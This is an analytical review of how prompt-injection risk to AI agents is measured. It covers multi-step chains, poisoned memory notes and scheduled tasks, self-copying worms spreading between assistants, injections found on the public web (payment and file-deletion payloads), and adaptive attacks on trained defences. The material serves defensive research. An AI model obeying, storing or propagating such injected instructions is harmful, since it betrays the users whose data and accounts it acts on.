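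That second assumption is doubtful, because the cleansed state includes content that the agent failed to retrieve. A file that the agent ignores in the third task may still be there in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that content removed by summarising is very unlikely to reappear. But they report only the outcome at the end of each chain, which cannot show how often unused content comes back.

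The model also has no state for an attack that triggers too early. The paper counts a five-task attack as successful only if the harmful action happens in the fifth task and not before. If it happens in the third, the user is compromised but the attack counts as a failure, so 1.11% could be well below the share of users harmed at some point in the chain.

Zhang and colleagues then put an upper limit on γ:

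γ ≤ P(retrieved) × P(survives summarising) × P(acted on)

They say the limit holds even if failures at these steps tend to occur together, because this would lower the chance of the content getting through all three, but it would raise that chance. For example, if retrieval and summarising each preserve the content 90% of the time and always fail together, the content gets through both 90% of the time, not 81%. The product is therefore not a safe upper limit, and a defender who relied on it could underestimate how long malicious content lasts.

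### How soon agents act

The form of a path model also depends on how long an injected text stays dangerous after the agent reads it. A single probability per exposure would be enough if nearly all the danger came at the next action, but the model would need a hazard for each turn if the danger continued.

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks on nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, attacking each model in 576 runs. The attacks hijacked 82% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. In 89% to 100% of the hijacked runs, the agent's first action after reading the injected text was the malicious tool call.

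The most resistant model, Qwen3-14B, was hijacked in 81.9% of runs, and 98.6% of those hijackings were immediate. Its hazard at the first action was therefore about 81%. Only about 6% of the runs still clean after that were hijacked later.

Another measure in the paper casts some doubt on these figures. In every hijacked run of Qwen3-4B, the agent made the malicious call immediately, but its first action after the injection differed from what it would do without an attack in only 9% of those runs. The comparison may be based only on which tool the agent called, and a bank transfer could be for either the user or the attacker. If the check for hijacking has the same limitation, it has counted some of the user's own payments as attacks.

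Wang also found that most compromised agents acted quickly. When compromised, GPT-4o-mini always acted within two steps of exposure, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's whole task first and acted up to 12 steps after exposure. A test that stopped after three steps would have recorded those runs as failed attacks. Using one probability per exposure is a reasonable simplification for instructions that can take effect immediately, if testers watch the agent until the session ends.

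### What a path model needs

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure a step using attacks that have reached it. The researchers save the agent's context at the moment the injected text first enters it. They rebuild that context exactly and let the agent continue from it many times, recording whether it complies at any later point. The share of continuations in which it complies estimates the probability of compromise given that exposure. The method does not require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

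Testers could do the same with memory by starting later sessions from notes that an attacked agent wrote, instead of notes they composed themselves. This would avoid the mistake in the DeepSeek example. It would also help with a shortage of data, because each step leaves fewer attacks for the next. Only three of GPT-5-mini's 20 relay runs got past the memory write, and at that rate, collecting 100 poisoned memories would take about 670 attacks. All three runs went on to succeed, but three out of three is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Rerunning the later steps many times from each memory gives a better estimate for that memory, but even a thousand reruns from three memories cover only three wordings of the instruction.

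Encounter rates have to come from the operator's own tasks, because they depend on which tools those tasks use and when the agent stops. The records should also include the wording of the instruction at each step, which model wrote it, and how many tasks have passed since it was written, because each of these may change the probability of the next step. An analyst who has only separately measured rates should report the full range of combined probabilities consistent with those rates.

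The result then needs checking against complete attacks that were not used to estimate the steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over an organisation's network domain. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gives 8.4%, while evidence on the full chain gives 60%. The paper treats the sevenfold gap as an open question and excludes the lower figure from its harm calculations. Dependence between the phases could explain the gap, but so could outdated inputs, since the phase estimates come from a 2025 publication and the 60% refers to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. Until the cause is known, the 60% figure is better for planning because it requires no assumption about how the phases are related.

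## Whether compromise ends with the session and the agent

The attack success rate, the time to compromise and the absorbing Markov chain all stop at the first harmful action, but an attack can continue long after that. Once the invented email assistant has stored the rule about contracts, it can send the attacker a copy of every contract that follows. If the user sends 60 contracts before anyone deletes the rule, a test that ends with the first one misses 59 of the 60 thefts. It also misses any later harm if the assistant copies the rule into a shared file and a colleague's assistant adopts it.

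### Planting and triggering

Two rates describe an attack that goes through an agent's storage. The *plant rate* is the share of attacks that get an instruction stored. The *trigger rate* is the share of stored instructions that the agent later acts on.

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CarryoverBench that scores the two separately. The agent runs on Nanobot, an open-source assistant program that keeps two files between sessions. One is a memory file, which the software adds to the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. The other lists scheduled tasks. Every 30 minutes by default, a timer wakes the agent to carry out whatever that file lists, with no user present. The attacker cannot edit either file and controls only a piece of text that the agent reads once, such as an email.

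The benchmark has 12 scenarios, including banking, shopping and travel booking, and 101 attack tasks. The attacker wants an immediate action in 35 of the attacks, a scheduled task in 30, and a note in memory in 36. If the attacker succeeds in planting a scheduled task or note, the researchers run five more rounds, each with a fresh agent that has the stored files but no chat history. In the scheduled rounds, the agent receives only the timer's prompt. In the memory rounds, the user makes a follow-up request in the same area of work.

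A program then searches the agent's tool calls for the attacker's address or link. Xu and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because the injected text might manipulate it too. The program misses addresses that the agent has rewritten beyond recognition, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

The table gives each result as a share of all attacks of that type. "Triggered" means in at least one of the five rounds.

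| Model | Immediate action | Scheduled task planted | Scheduled task triggered | Memory note planted | Memory note triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

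Across the five models, agents later acted on 58 of the 62 scheduled tasks they stored and 48 of the 61 memory notes. An attacker's main difficulty was therefore getting the instruction stored.

The software partly explains these trigger rates, because the models had been told to trust their own files. Nanobot introduces the memory file with an instruction to apply saved preferences automatically, without asking for confirmation, and the timer's prompt gives a similar instruction about scheduled tasks.

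The two rates can differ, as they did for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. GPT-5.4 stored one of the 30 scheduled tasks and acted on it in four of the five rounds. Its trigger rate is 100%, but one stored task is weak evidence of whether it would act on the next. GLM-5 stored nine of the 36 memory notes and acted on four, a trigger rate of 44% with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 79%.

According to the logs, GLM-5's rate was lower because it paused for the user's confirmation when a tool call would have sent something to an unfamiliar address, not because it recognised the notes as malicious. When the timer started it with no user present, it acted on all 12 scheduled tasks it had stored.

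A benchmark can also miss harm that occurs in the session where the agent stores the note. In one attack on GLM-5, the agent followed the note once in that session and sent the attacker a summary of the user's posts, but it did not do so again in the five later rounds. CarryoverBench scores memory attacks only on those rounds, so it counts this attack as a failure.

### Five rounds without decay

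Xu and colleagues conclude that stored instructions keep triggering without measurable decay. The results for memory notes support this, with 40 triggers in the first round and 41 in the fifth. For scheduled tasks, triggers fell from 55 to 50. That small fall may be chance, but if it continued at the same pace, the number would halve about every 29 rounds, or 15 hours at the default interval. Five rounds are too few to distinguish decay that slow from no decay.

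The design also made persistence likely. All the models ran at temperature zero, the stored files did not change, and the agents received the same prompt in every round with no other work in between. The paper describes each round as "an effectively identical input", so the five rounds are closer to repeats of one test than to observations of an agent over five days.

Two more experiments in the same study suggest that triggers do become rarer in more varied conditions. One repeated the memory attacks on Hermes, another open-source agent program. Qwen3 stored 12 notes and acted on eight of them in the first round, but on only three or four in each later round. The notes were still in memory, but the agent had found files left over from earlier rounds and treated the job as already done.

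In the other experiment, the researchers saved 34 notes that GLM-5 and Qwen3 had written to memory during attacks and gave each note to four fresh agents, each with a different request. Twenty notes triggered when the user repeated the original request, and 20 when the user rephrased it. None triggered when the user asked for something different in the same area of work or for something unrelated, though with only 34 notes, the true rate for those requests could be as high as about 8%. The five-round trigger rates for memory are therefore close to a worst case, in which the user keeps returning to the task the attacker had in mind. Scheduled tasks don't have this limit because they run without a request from the user.

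The agents did nothing to remove the planted instructions. In another test, Xu and colleagues explicitly told three of the models that they could inspect, edit and delete the contents of both files, but none removed a planted entry in any of the five rounds. If that is typical, an instruction stays until a person or a separate program deletes it.

### Expected harmful actions per attack

A measure that includes repeated harm has to count actions. An attack causes a harmful action in a given session if the agent stored the instruction, the instruction is still there, and it triggers. Adding up the probabilities over all later sessions gives

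expected harmful actions = *p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the plant rate, *q* is the trigger rate per session while the instruction is in storage, and *L* is the mean number of sessions before removal. If each session has a fixed chance *r* of ending with removal, *L* is 1/*r*. Sessions do not have to be independent for this to hold, because expected values add up either way.

For GPT-5.4's scheduled tasks, *p* is 1/30 and *q* is 4/5. Suppose that nobody looks at the file for 30 days (an invented figure). The timer wakes the agent 48 times a day, so *L* is 1,440 and the expected number of harmful actions is about 38 per attack. An immediate attack on the same model succeeds 22.9% of the time and acts once, so its expected number is 0.23. The scheduled attack succeeds about one-seventh as often as the immediate one but causes about 170 times as many harmful actions on average. Its expected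 total exceeds that of the immediate attack after nine wake-ups, or four and a half hours.

The figure of 38 is based on one planted task, and the uncertainty in *p* alone means it could be anywhere from about 1 to 200. It is still useful for comparing remedies. Emptying the task file every night would limit *L* to 48 and the expected number of actions to about 1.3, without changing the model.

GLM-5's memory notes had a much higher plant rate, and 11.1% of all attacks triggered in every round. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a note lasts for 100 sessions and the user makes a relevant request in one session out of 20. The expected number of triggers is then 0.111 × 5, or about 0.6. The channel with the lower plant rate does more damage in this example because it gets many more opportunities.

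An operator can try to reduce any of the three factors. Xu and colleagues tested defences that give the model extra text, which mostly affected *p*. A list of general safety principles cut GLM-5's plant rate for scheduled tasks from 40.0% to 3.3%, but Qwen3's rate for memory notes rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. Marking the stored files as untrusted hardly changed *q*. An operator can reduce *L* without relying on the model's judgement.

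The formula can be badly wrong if *q* and *L* are averages over different kinds of instruction. In an invented example, half of all stored instructions trigger in every session, and the user notices and deletes them after two sessions. The other half trigger in 2% of sessions and last for 200. Multiplying the average trigger rate by the average life gives 0.51 × 101, or about 52 actions per stored instruction, but the true average is (1 × 2 + 0.02 × 200)/2 = 3. Instructions that act often are easier to notice, so testers should count each instruction's actions over its life and average those counts.

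Harmful actions also differ in how much harm they do. Sending the same price list to an attacker 38 times is hardly worse than sending it once, while a rule that forwards each day's new mail does more harm every time it runs. An operator who can estimate the harm from each action should add up those estimates.

### Why memory studies report such different rates

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents such as news articles, legal filings and code could make six models remember false statements about their users. Of its 700 test cases, 200 involved statements meant to change the agent's later actions, such as where it should upload files. When the model itself decided what to save, the share of these statements it stored ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. In CarryoverBench, GPT-5.4 stored 8.3% of the memory notes.

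Most of the difference probably comes from the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that got statements stored, with one language model proposing texts and another criticising the failures. On the same 200 cases, GPT-5.4 stored only 3.0% when they used a simpler attack from earlier research. A single model's plant rate can therefore vary more than thirtyfold with the quality of the attack. CarryoverBench's attacks mostly share one style of writing, and the benchmark reports no comparable search for the best text.

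The software matters as well. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.4's plant rate fell to 61.5%.

To study how false memories affect later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues placed some among genuine memories and started a new session. They distinguish *retrieval*, in which the memory system puts the false memory in the context, from *use*, in which the agent's behaviour reflects it. When the user's request was related to the false memory, the system retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time, and the agent used 60% to 89% of the false memories retrieved. When the request was unrelated, the rates were 13% to 18% for retrieval and 6% to 17% for use.

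The whole attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the user's next request was related and 0% to 5% of the time when it was unrelated. As in the CarryoverBench experiment with different follow-ups, the user's next request was one of the main influences on risk. In each study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the attacker's text but usually acted on it once it was stored.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) report the highest storage rate in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, for an attack called GhostWriter. They sent emails and calendar invitations to assistants with five different memory designs, each running on four models. The assistants stored the attacker's content in about 98% of cases, and the average activation rate was about 60%. Activation means that the stored content changed how the agent handled a later, harmless request.

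A storage rate of 98% is weak evidence of the models' judgement because most of these designs save every input by default. Only the two that rewrite content before saving it had rates below 100%. Torres and colleagues also planted an ordinary injection text from AgentDojo, which the assistants stored about as often. Its later activation rate was only 0% to 16.7%, partly because the memory system seldom retrieved it. Storing the text is therefore a small part of the attack when an assistant saves everything.

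The table compares how the three studies define their rates.

| Study | How text gets into storage | Later request | What the rate of acting is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The agent writes it to a file | The timer's prompt, or the same related request five times | Stored instructions, counting any of five rounds |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The agent or a separate program selects it | Half related, half unrelated | Retrieved memories, in one later task |
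| Torres and colleagues | Most designs save all input | One request that matches the attack | Retrieved memories, after one request |

The attacks and the assistants can't be ranked by comparing these percentages. For example, an instruction with an independent 30% chance of triggering in each session would have a trigger rate of 30% in a test with one later session, and 83% in a test that counts a trigger in any of five later sessions. Multiplying GhostWriter's plant rate by CarryoverBench's trigger rate would also misapply the chain rule, because CarryoverBench's rate comes from different texts in different software.

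An assistant's existing legitimate memories can also change the result. Many memory systems retrieve only the few entries that best match the user's request, so a false entry has to outrank the genuine ones on the same subject. Torres and colleagues gave each assistant the memories of five simulated working days before they attacked it. An assistant with two years of memories would have many more competing entries, and some, such as a dozen genuine messages from a colleague's real address, might contradict the attacker's claim. A test on a short history may therefore overstate the danger to a long-standing user. Nanobot loads the whole memory file into every session, so genuine notes can contradict a false one but can't keep it from being loaded. Testers could measure the effect by repeating attacks on memories of several sizes.

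### AgentWorm's projection

If a compromised agent can pass the attacker's instruction to other agents, counting only its own harmful actions understates the harm. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, which here is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. The number of compromised agents tends to grow if the reproduction number stays above one, and the spread dies out if it stays below one.

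*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-copying attacks on agents running OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant program. An attack counted as successful only if its instruction entered the agent's permanent configuration, took effect after a restart and then appeared in the agent's reply to a routine message in a new channel. In 2,250 trials, the attack success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In each of 90 further trials, the instruction was still in the configuration after five restarts.

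The paper then projects how such an attack would spread among 40,000 agents. It uses the SIS model, named after the sequence susceptible, infected, susceptible, because an agent that someone has cleaned can catch the infection again. In each cycle of interaction, every infected agent contacts *k* others, and each contact succeeds with a probability equal to the ASR. Operators clean a share γ of the infected agents per cycle. The model converts both into continuous rates:

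*b* = ln(1 + *k* × ASR)

*g* = −ln(1 − γ)

If *I* is the infected share of all agents, it changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *b* × *I* × (1 − *I*) − *g* × *I*

New infections slow down as *I* grows because more of the contacts are with agents already infected. The share stops changing when new infections and cleaning balance, which happens at

long-run infected share = 1 − *g*/*b*

For the most resistant of the five models, with five contacts per cycle, an ASR of 40% and 5% of infections cleaned per cycle, *b* is ln 3, or about 1.099, and *g* is about 0.051. The long-run share is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%.

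The 40% ASR comes from experiments, but halving it to 20% would lower the long-run share only to 93%. The number of contacts and the cleaning rate affect the share much more, and both are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts conservative. The table keeps the ASR at 40% and varies the other two.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected share, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected share, 50% cleaned per cycle |
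|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 | 85% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives the reproduction number, R₀, as 5 × 0.40 = 2.0, but this is the number of new infections per cycle. With 5% cleaning, an infection lasts about 20 cycles, and over that time an infected agent in a clean population would infect about *b*/*g* = 21 others. The distinction matters when contact is rare. With 0.2 contacts per cycle, a third of all agents end up infected because cleaning is so slow, even though the number of new infections per cycle is only 0.08.

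### Simulated spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates individual agents instead of using a formula. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants cannot message one another. An infection spreads only when an infected assistant writes a file, another person asks their assistant to read it, and that assistant stores the attacker's instruction. In the main version of the attack, a service run by the attacker restores the original text at each step, so blocking access to that service would stop this version.

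The paper treats the spread of an infection as a survival problem, with time measured in hops from one assistant to the next. Some simulations end while the infection is still spreading, so the paper treats those runs as censored and uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the estimated chance that a chain continues at each hop was 71%, so about half the remaining chains end every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 98%, but 65 of the 69 runs used were censored, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far those chains would eventually go.

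The larger simulations are the best comparison with AgentWorm's projection. There were 12 runs, one for each combination of four models and three workplaces. Each run had 30 assistants, three infected files at the start and up to 60 time steps. The infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Assistants infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below one as uninfected assistants ran out.

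These shares do not confirm the projection's 95%. They include every assistant that was ever infected in simulations without cleaning, whereas the SIS model gives the share infected at a given time despite continual cleaning.

The infection also spread differently, with the number of infected assistants growing roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those 14 infected eight more, for a total of 22 of the run's 30 infections.

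Infections grew roughly linearly in the simulations, which the paper attributes to how seldom clean assistants came across an infected file. If every infected agent exposed the same number of others to the attack in every cycle, twice as many infected agents would cause twice as many new infections, and growth would be exponential until clean agents became scarce. That assumption failed partly because infected assistants often left the attack out of the files they wrote. They reproduced the attacker's goal in 69% of those files, and about half as often on GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. Some assistants also had many more readers than others, and the three that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

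A clean assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 40% in the worked example. The shortage of infected files limited spread more than assistants' resistance did, since only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected.

This does not yet prove that large outbreaks would grow linearly. Starting with three infected files and only 30 assistants leaves little room for repeated doubling, and the middle of an exponential outbreak in a small population also looks fairly linear. The researchers also designed the workflows that determined which assistants read which files. Simulations with thousands of assistants, using records of real file sharing, would be a better test.

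Copying errors can slow the spread too. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five hops. When the attacker's text travelled unchanged, as a web page or a software package, chains averaged 4.1 to 4.8 hops. When each agent had to write the text out again, the average fell to 3.0 because the wording became vaguer and less commanding. The SIS projection uses the same ASR for every hop. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower than in their tests, since other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice the requests.

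### What uneven spread changes

Two attacks with the same reproduction number can have very different chances of causing an outbreak. Suppose every infected agent infects exactly two others. In a large population, an outbreak that starts with one agent then never dies out by chance. Now suppose instead that half of all infected agents infect nobody and the other half infect four (both cases are invented). The average is still two, but the chance *x* that the outbreak dies out satisfies

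*x* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *x*⁴

The first term is the chance that the first agent infects no others, and the second is the chance that it infects four agents whose outbreaks all die out. The solution is about 54%. An operator who has seen several infections disappear without spreading should therefore not conclude that the next one will disappear too.

An attack can cause serious harm even with a reproduction number below one. If each infected agent infects *R* others on average, the expected size of the outbreak is 1 + *R* + *R*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *R*) agents. Including this in the earlier formula gives

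expected harmful actions = *p* × *q* × *L* / (1 − *R*)

Suppose the plant rate on the first agent is 5%, each infected agent takes ten harmful actions before somebody cleans it, and *R* is 0.9. The expected number of harmful actions is then 0.05 × 10 × 10 = 5, compared with 0.5 if the attack could not spread. The probability that the first agent is compromised is 5% in both cases.

Faster cleaning reduces harm in two ways, because an agent that stays infected for half as long takes half as many harmful actions and has about half as much time to infect others. In the invented example, halving *L* also halves *R* to 0.45, and the expected number of harmful actions falls elevenfold, from 5 to about 0.45.

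This calculation assumes that cleaning an agent also stops the spread from files it has already infected, which was not true in the simulations. An infected file stays in circulation after its author's assistant is clean and can reinfect that assistant. One chain of infections stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. In such a system, *L* has to include the sessions after reinfection, and an operator who only resets memories will overestimate how much that helps. Finding and removing a few widely read files could help more.

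### What long-running field data would show

There is some evidence that attempts at this kind of spread already occur outside research papers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with injected instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no effects outside simulated tools. The post count measures exposure at most, since it doesn't show how many agents stored an instruction, how long they kept it or whether they passed it on.

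To find that out, operators would have to follow many deployed agents for months. For each stored instruction, they would record when it arrived, which later sessions loaded it, when it triggered, and when and why it disappeared. *L* is censored for instructions still in place at the end, so operators could use the Kaplan–Meier estimator again, with removal as the event.

Harmful actions can happen more than once, so counting them needs a different estimator. The *mean cumulative function* is the average number of events per agent up to time *t*:

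*M*(*t*) = sum, over all sessions up to *t*, of (harmful actions in that session / agents still under observation)

In an invented example, 1,000 assistants run for a year, and ten of them carry an instruction that triggers one harmful action a week. The share compromised is 1% after a week and still 1% at the end of the year. The mean cumulative function rises from 0.01 to 0.52, or 520 harmful actions in total. If the curve flattened after a few weeks while the instructions remained in storage, the agents would be acting on them less often, as Qwen3 did on Hermes. A curve that stayed straight would support the claim that the effect does not decay much better than five identical rounds can.

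Estimating the reproduction number requires a record of which file or message infected each agent. It also requires a large sample, because a few agents do most of the spreading. If the most active fifth cause 69% of transmissions, a study that traces ten infected agents has about an 11% chance of including none of that fifth. A study that misses them would, on average, estimate only about 39% of the true value, so it would put a reproduction number of 2 at about 0.8.

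Data from several organisations would also show which model of spread to use. If the number of infected agents doubled at regular intervals, operators could plan with a projection like AgentWorm's, using the measured number of contacts in place of the assumed five. If the number of infected agents rose by about the same amount each week, operators would learn more from tracking who opens the most widely shared files.

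## Whether test results predict what happens to deployed agents

To turn an attack success rate into a forecast, an operator also has to know how many outside documents the agent reads and what share of them are poisoned. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of compromises per day:

documents read per day × share poisoned × success rate per exposure

Suppose an agent reads 200 outside documents a day, one document in 100,000 is poisoned, and each poisoned document it reads has a 0.5% chance of compromising it. The expected rate is 200 × 0.00001 × 0.005 = 0.00001 compromises a day, or one every 100,000 days. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same attack success rate.

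| Case | Exposures per day | Compromises per day | Mean time to a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ordinary reading | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 100,000 days |
| 10,000 such agents | 20 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| One agent that an attacker sends five poisoned emails a day | 5 | 0.025 | 40 days |

The ASR is 0.5% in all three cases, but the risks differ. A single customer could reasonably ignore a mean time to compromise of 274 years, while a developer who supplies the agent to 10,000 customers should expect about 36 compromises a year. In the last row, an attacker targets one agent, and the chance of a compromise within 30 days is about 53% if the emails are independent attempts with equal chances, which they may not be.

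The average for the 10,000 agents could also mislead their developer. Suppose 100 of the agents read each poisoned page, and a page that hijacks one hijacks all 100. The average is still one compromise every ten days, but the compromises come 100 at a time, about once every 1,000 days. The developer would have a 48% chance of seeing none in the first two years.

### Injections on the public web

Two companies published searches for real injections in the same week of April 2026. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections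 included pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete the user's files, but the researchers saw little sign of advanced techniques.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google gives no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, but chance would not explain a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 unless a few large sites were responsible.

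The other report comes from Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against these attacks. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live websites. One gives an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another tells it to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a third asks for a poem about corn. Sewani does not say how many pages Forcepoint scanned, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the ten examples. He concludes that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon, but gives no example of an agent that obeyed.

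Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani does suspect organised tooling because the same wording appears on several sites, but this is weak evidence, since people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches in groups and individually, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. This is close to the invented figure of one in 100,000, but most of these injections would not seriously compromise an agent. The most common one tells the model to return random numbers. Many others forbid the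 reuse of personal information or try to make an AI reveal itself when it fills in a form.

The researchers added pages from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted the whole collection by purpose. They found 141 pages with destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and ten that tried to extract secrets or the developer's instructions. Even if all 151 pages had been in the crawl, they would have made up only one page in eight million. At that rate, the invented agent would have a mean time to compromise of eight million days, and 10,000 such agents would have one compromise about every two years. An operator who also counts attempts to manipulate an agent's recommendations would add as many as 1,257 pages, which raises the rate about ninefold. The exposure rate, like the success rate, therefore depends on which event counts as a compromise.

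These figures are lower bounds. The search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and a site could show an injection to AI agents but hide it from Common Crawl.

### Why a count of pages is not a count of exposures

The number of exposures a poisoned page causes depends on how many agents open it. The 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts (roughly, websites), and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites would probably encounter fewer injections than one that picks pages at random. An agent that screens job applications or compares small online shops might encounter more.

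The injection also has to reach the model. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. If an agent's software passes on only the page's text, the model never sees them. But removing a page's formatting can make hidden text look like an ordinary paragraph.

The researchers tested this by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code. The 3.9% figure may understate the risk per exposure, because a random sample of the injections would include some from headers and code comments. These disappear when a program extracts the text, so in some runs the model probably received no injection. When the models received the full server response,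 including headers, the rate was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed, largely because the input was too long.

None of these runs tested a complete agent. Switching to German in a summary shows that a model followed the instruction, but not that it would send someone's files to a stranger. A rate from this experiment therefore cannot simply replace the 0.5% in the invented example.

How long an injection stays online also matters, and it is easy to overestimate. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. But the sample includes only pages that still had one in October. It would miss a page whose injection was planted in March and removed in May, so long-lasting injections are overrepresented.

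They also reloaded pages in January 2026 and found that about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Some of these had been in job listings and forms that had since changed. To estimate how long injections last, researchers would have to record when each one first appears and follow it until it disappears, treating those still online when the study ends as censored.

Public web data also leave out the channel in the third row of the table. Common Crawl does not collect private email, shared company documents or most social media. An attacker who wants one company's contracts can use these instead of waiting for the company's assistant to find a web page. The web counts therefore help estimate the risk from untargeted attacks, but are almost no use for estimating the risk to a chosen target.

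### Attackers who revise their attacks

An agent chosen as a target may also face better attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE* that "adaptive" can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works or one who revises the attack after watching it fail. Their experiments test the second kind.

PIPETTE is a method for training an agent to resist injections. One model generates attacks and earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. The agent then trains on the successful attacks and learns to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. The researchers tested the trained agent on tasks from AgentDojo, which they had not used in training.

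They used five off-the-shelf attacks on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with one attempt each. They also ran two automated searches that revised the injection for up to about 250 attempts. The table gives the average for the off-the-shelf attacks and the result of the more successful search. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training methods.

| Model | Training against injection | Off-the-shelf attacks | Search with about 250 attempts |
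|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 10% |

Qwen3-4B, a fourth model trained with PIPETTE, had a rate of 0.48% against the off-the-shelf attacks, so three of the four models were below 0.5%.

The last two columns measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not show how much adaptation helps. The searches covered only 40 of the 420 combinations, which He and colleagues chose because off-the-shelf attacks had already worked on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. They describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate for all 420. The sample is also small, so the 10% for GPT-OSS-20B (four cases out of 40) is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24% for combinations of this kind.

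Comparisons between defences on the same model are more informative. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good against off-the-shelf attacks, at 0.52% and 0.48%. The search then broke 12 of the 40 cases with SecOPD and two with PIPETTE, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. A buyer who had seen only the first test would have had no reason to prefer either. (The comparison comes from PIPETTE's developers, so an independent repetition would be useful.)

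The searches were not especially strong attacks. A language model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and neither search had instructions aimed at PIPETTE. Against an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, the better search succeeded in 17.5% of its 40 cases, while a single fixed attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in the model's input succeeded in 30.5% of all 420 cases. A competent attacker would try the fixed attack first and revise it only if it failed. However, the search had access to every tool call the agent made, an advantage that a stranger sending an email usually lacks.

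*The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, similarly reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The number of successful attacks that a developer has found and trained on may also be a poor guide to how well an agent resists new ones. He et al. compared two tools for generating attacks on Qwen3-4B. The first succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while the second succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. After reinforcement learning on the larger set, the agent's highest attack success rate across three new attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on the smaller set. They think the first tool mostly reworded a few tricks, so its extra attacks taught the agent little.

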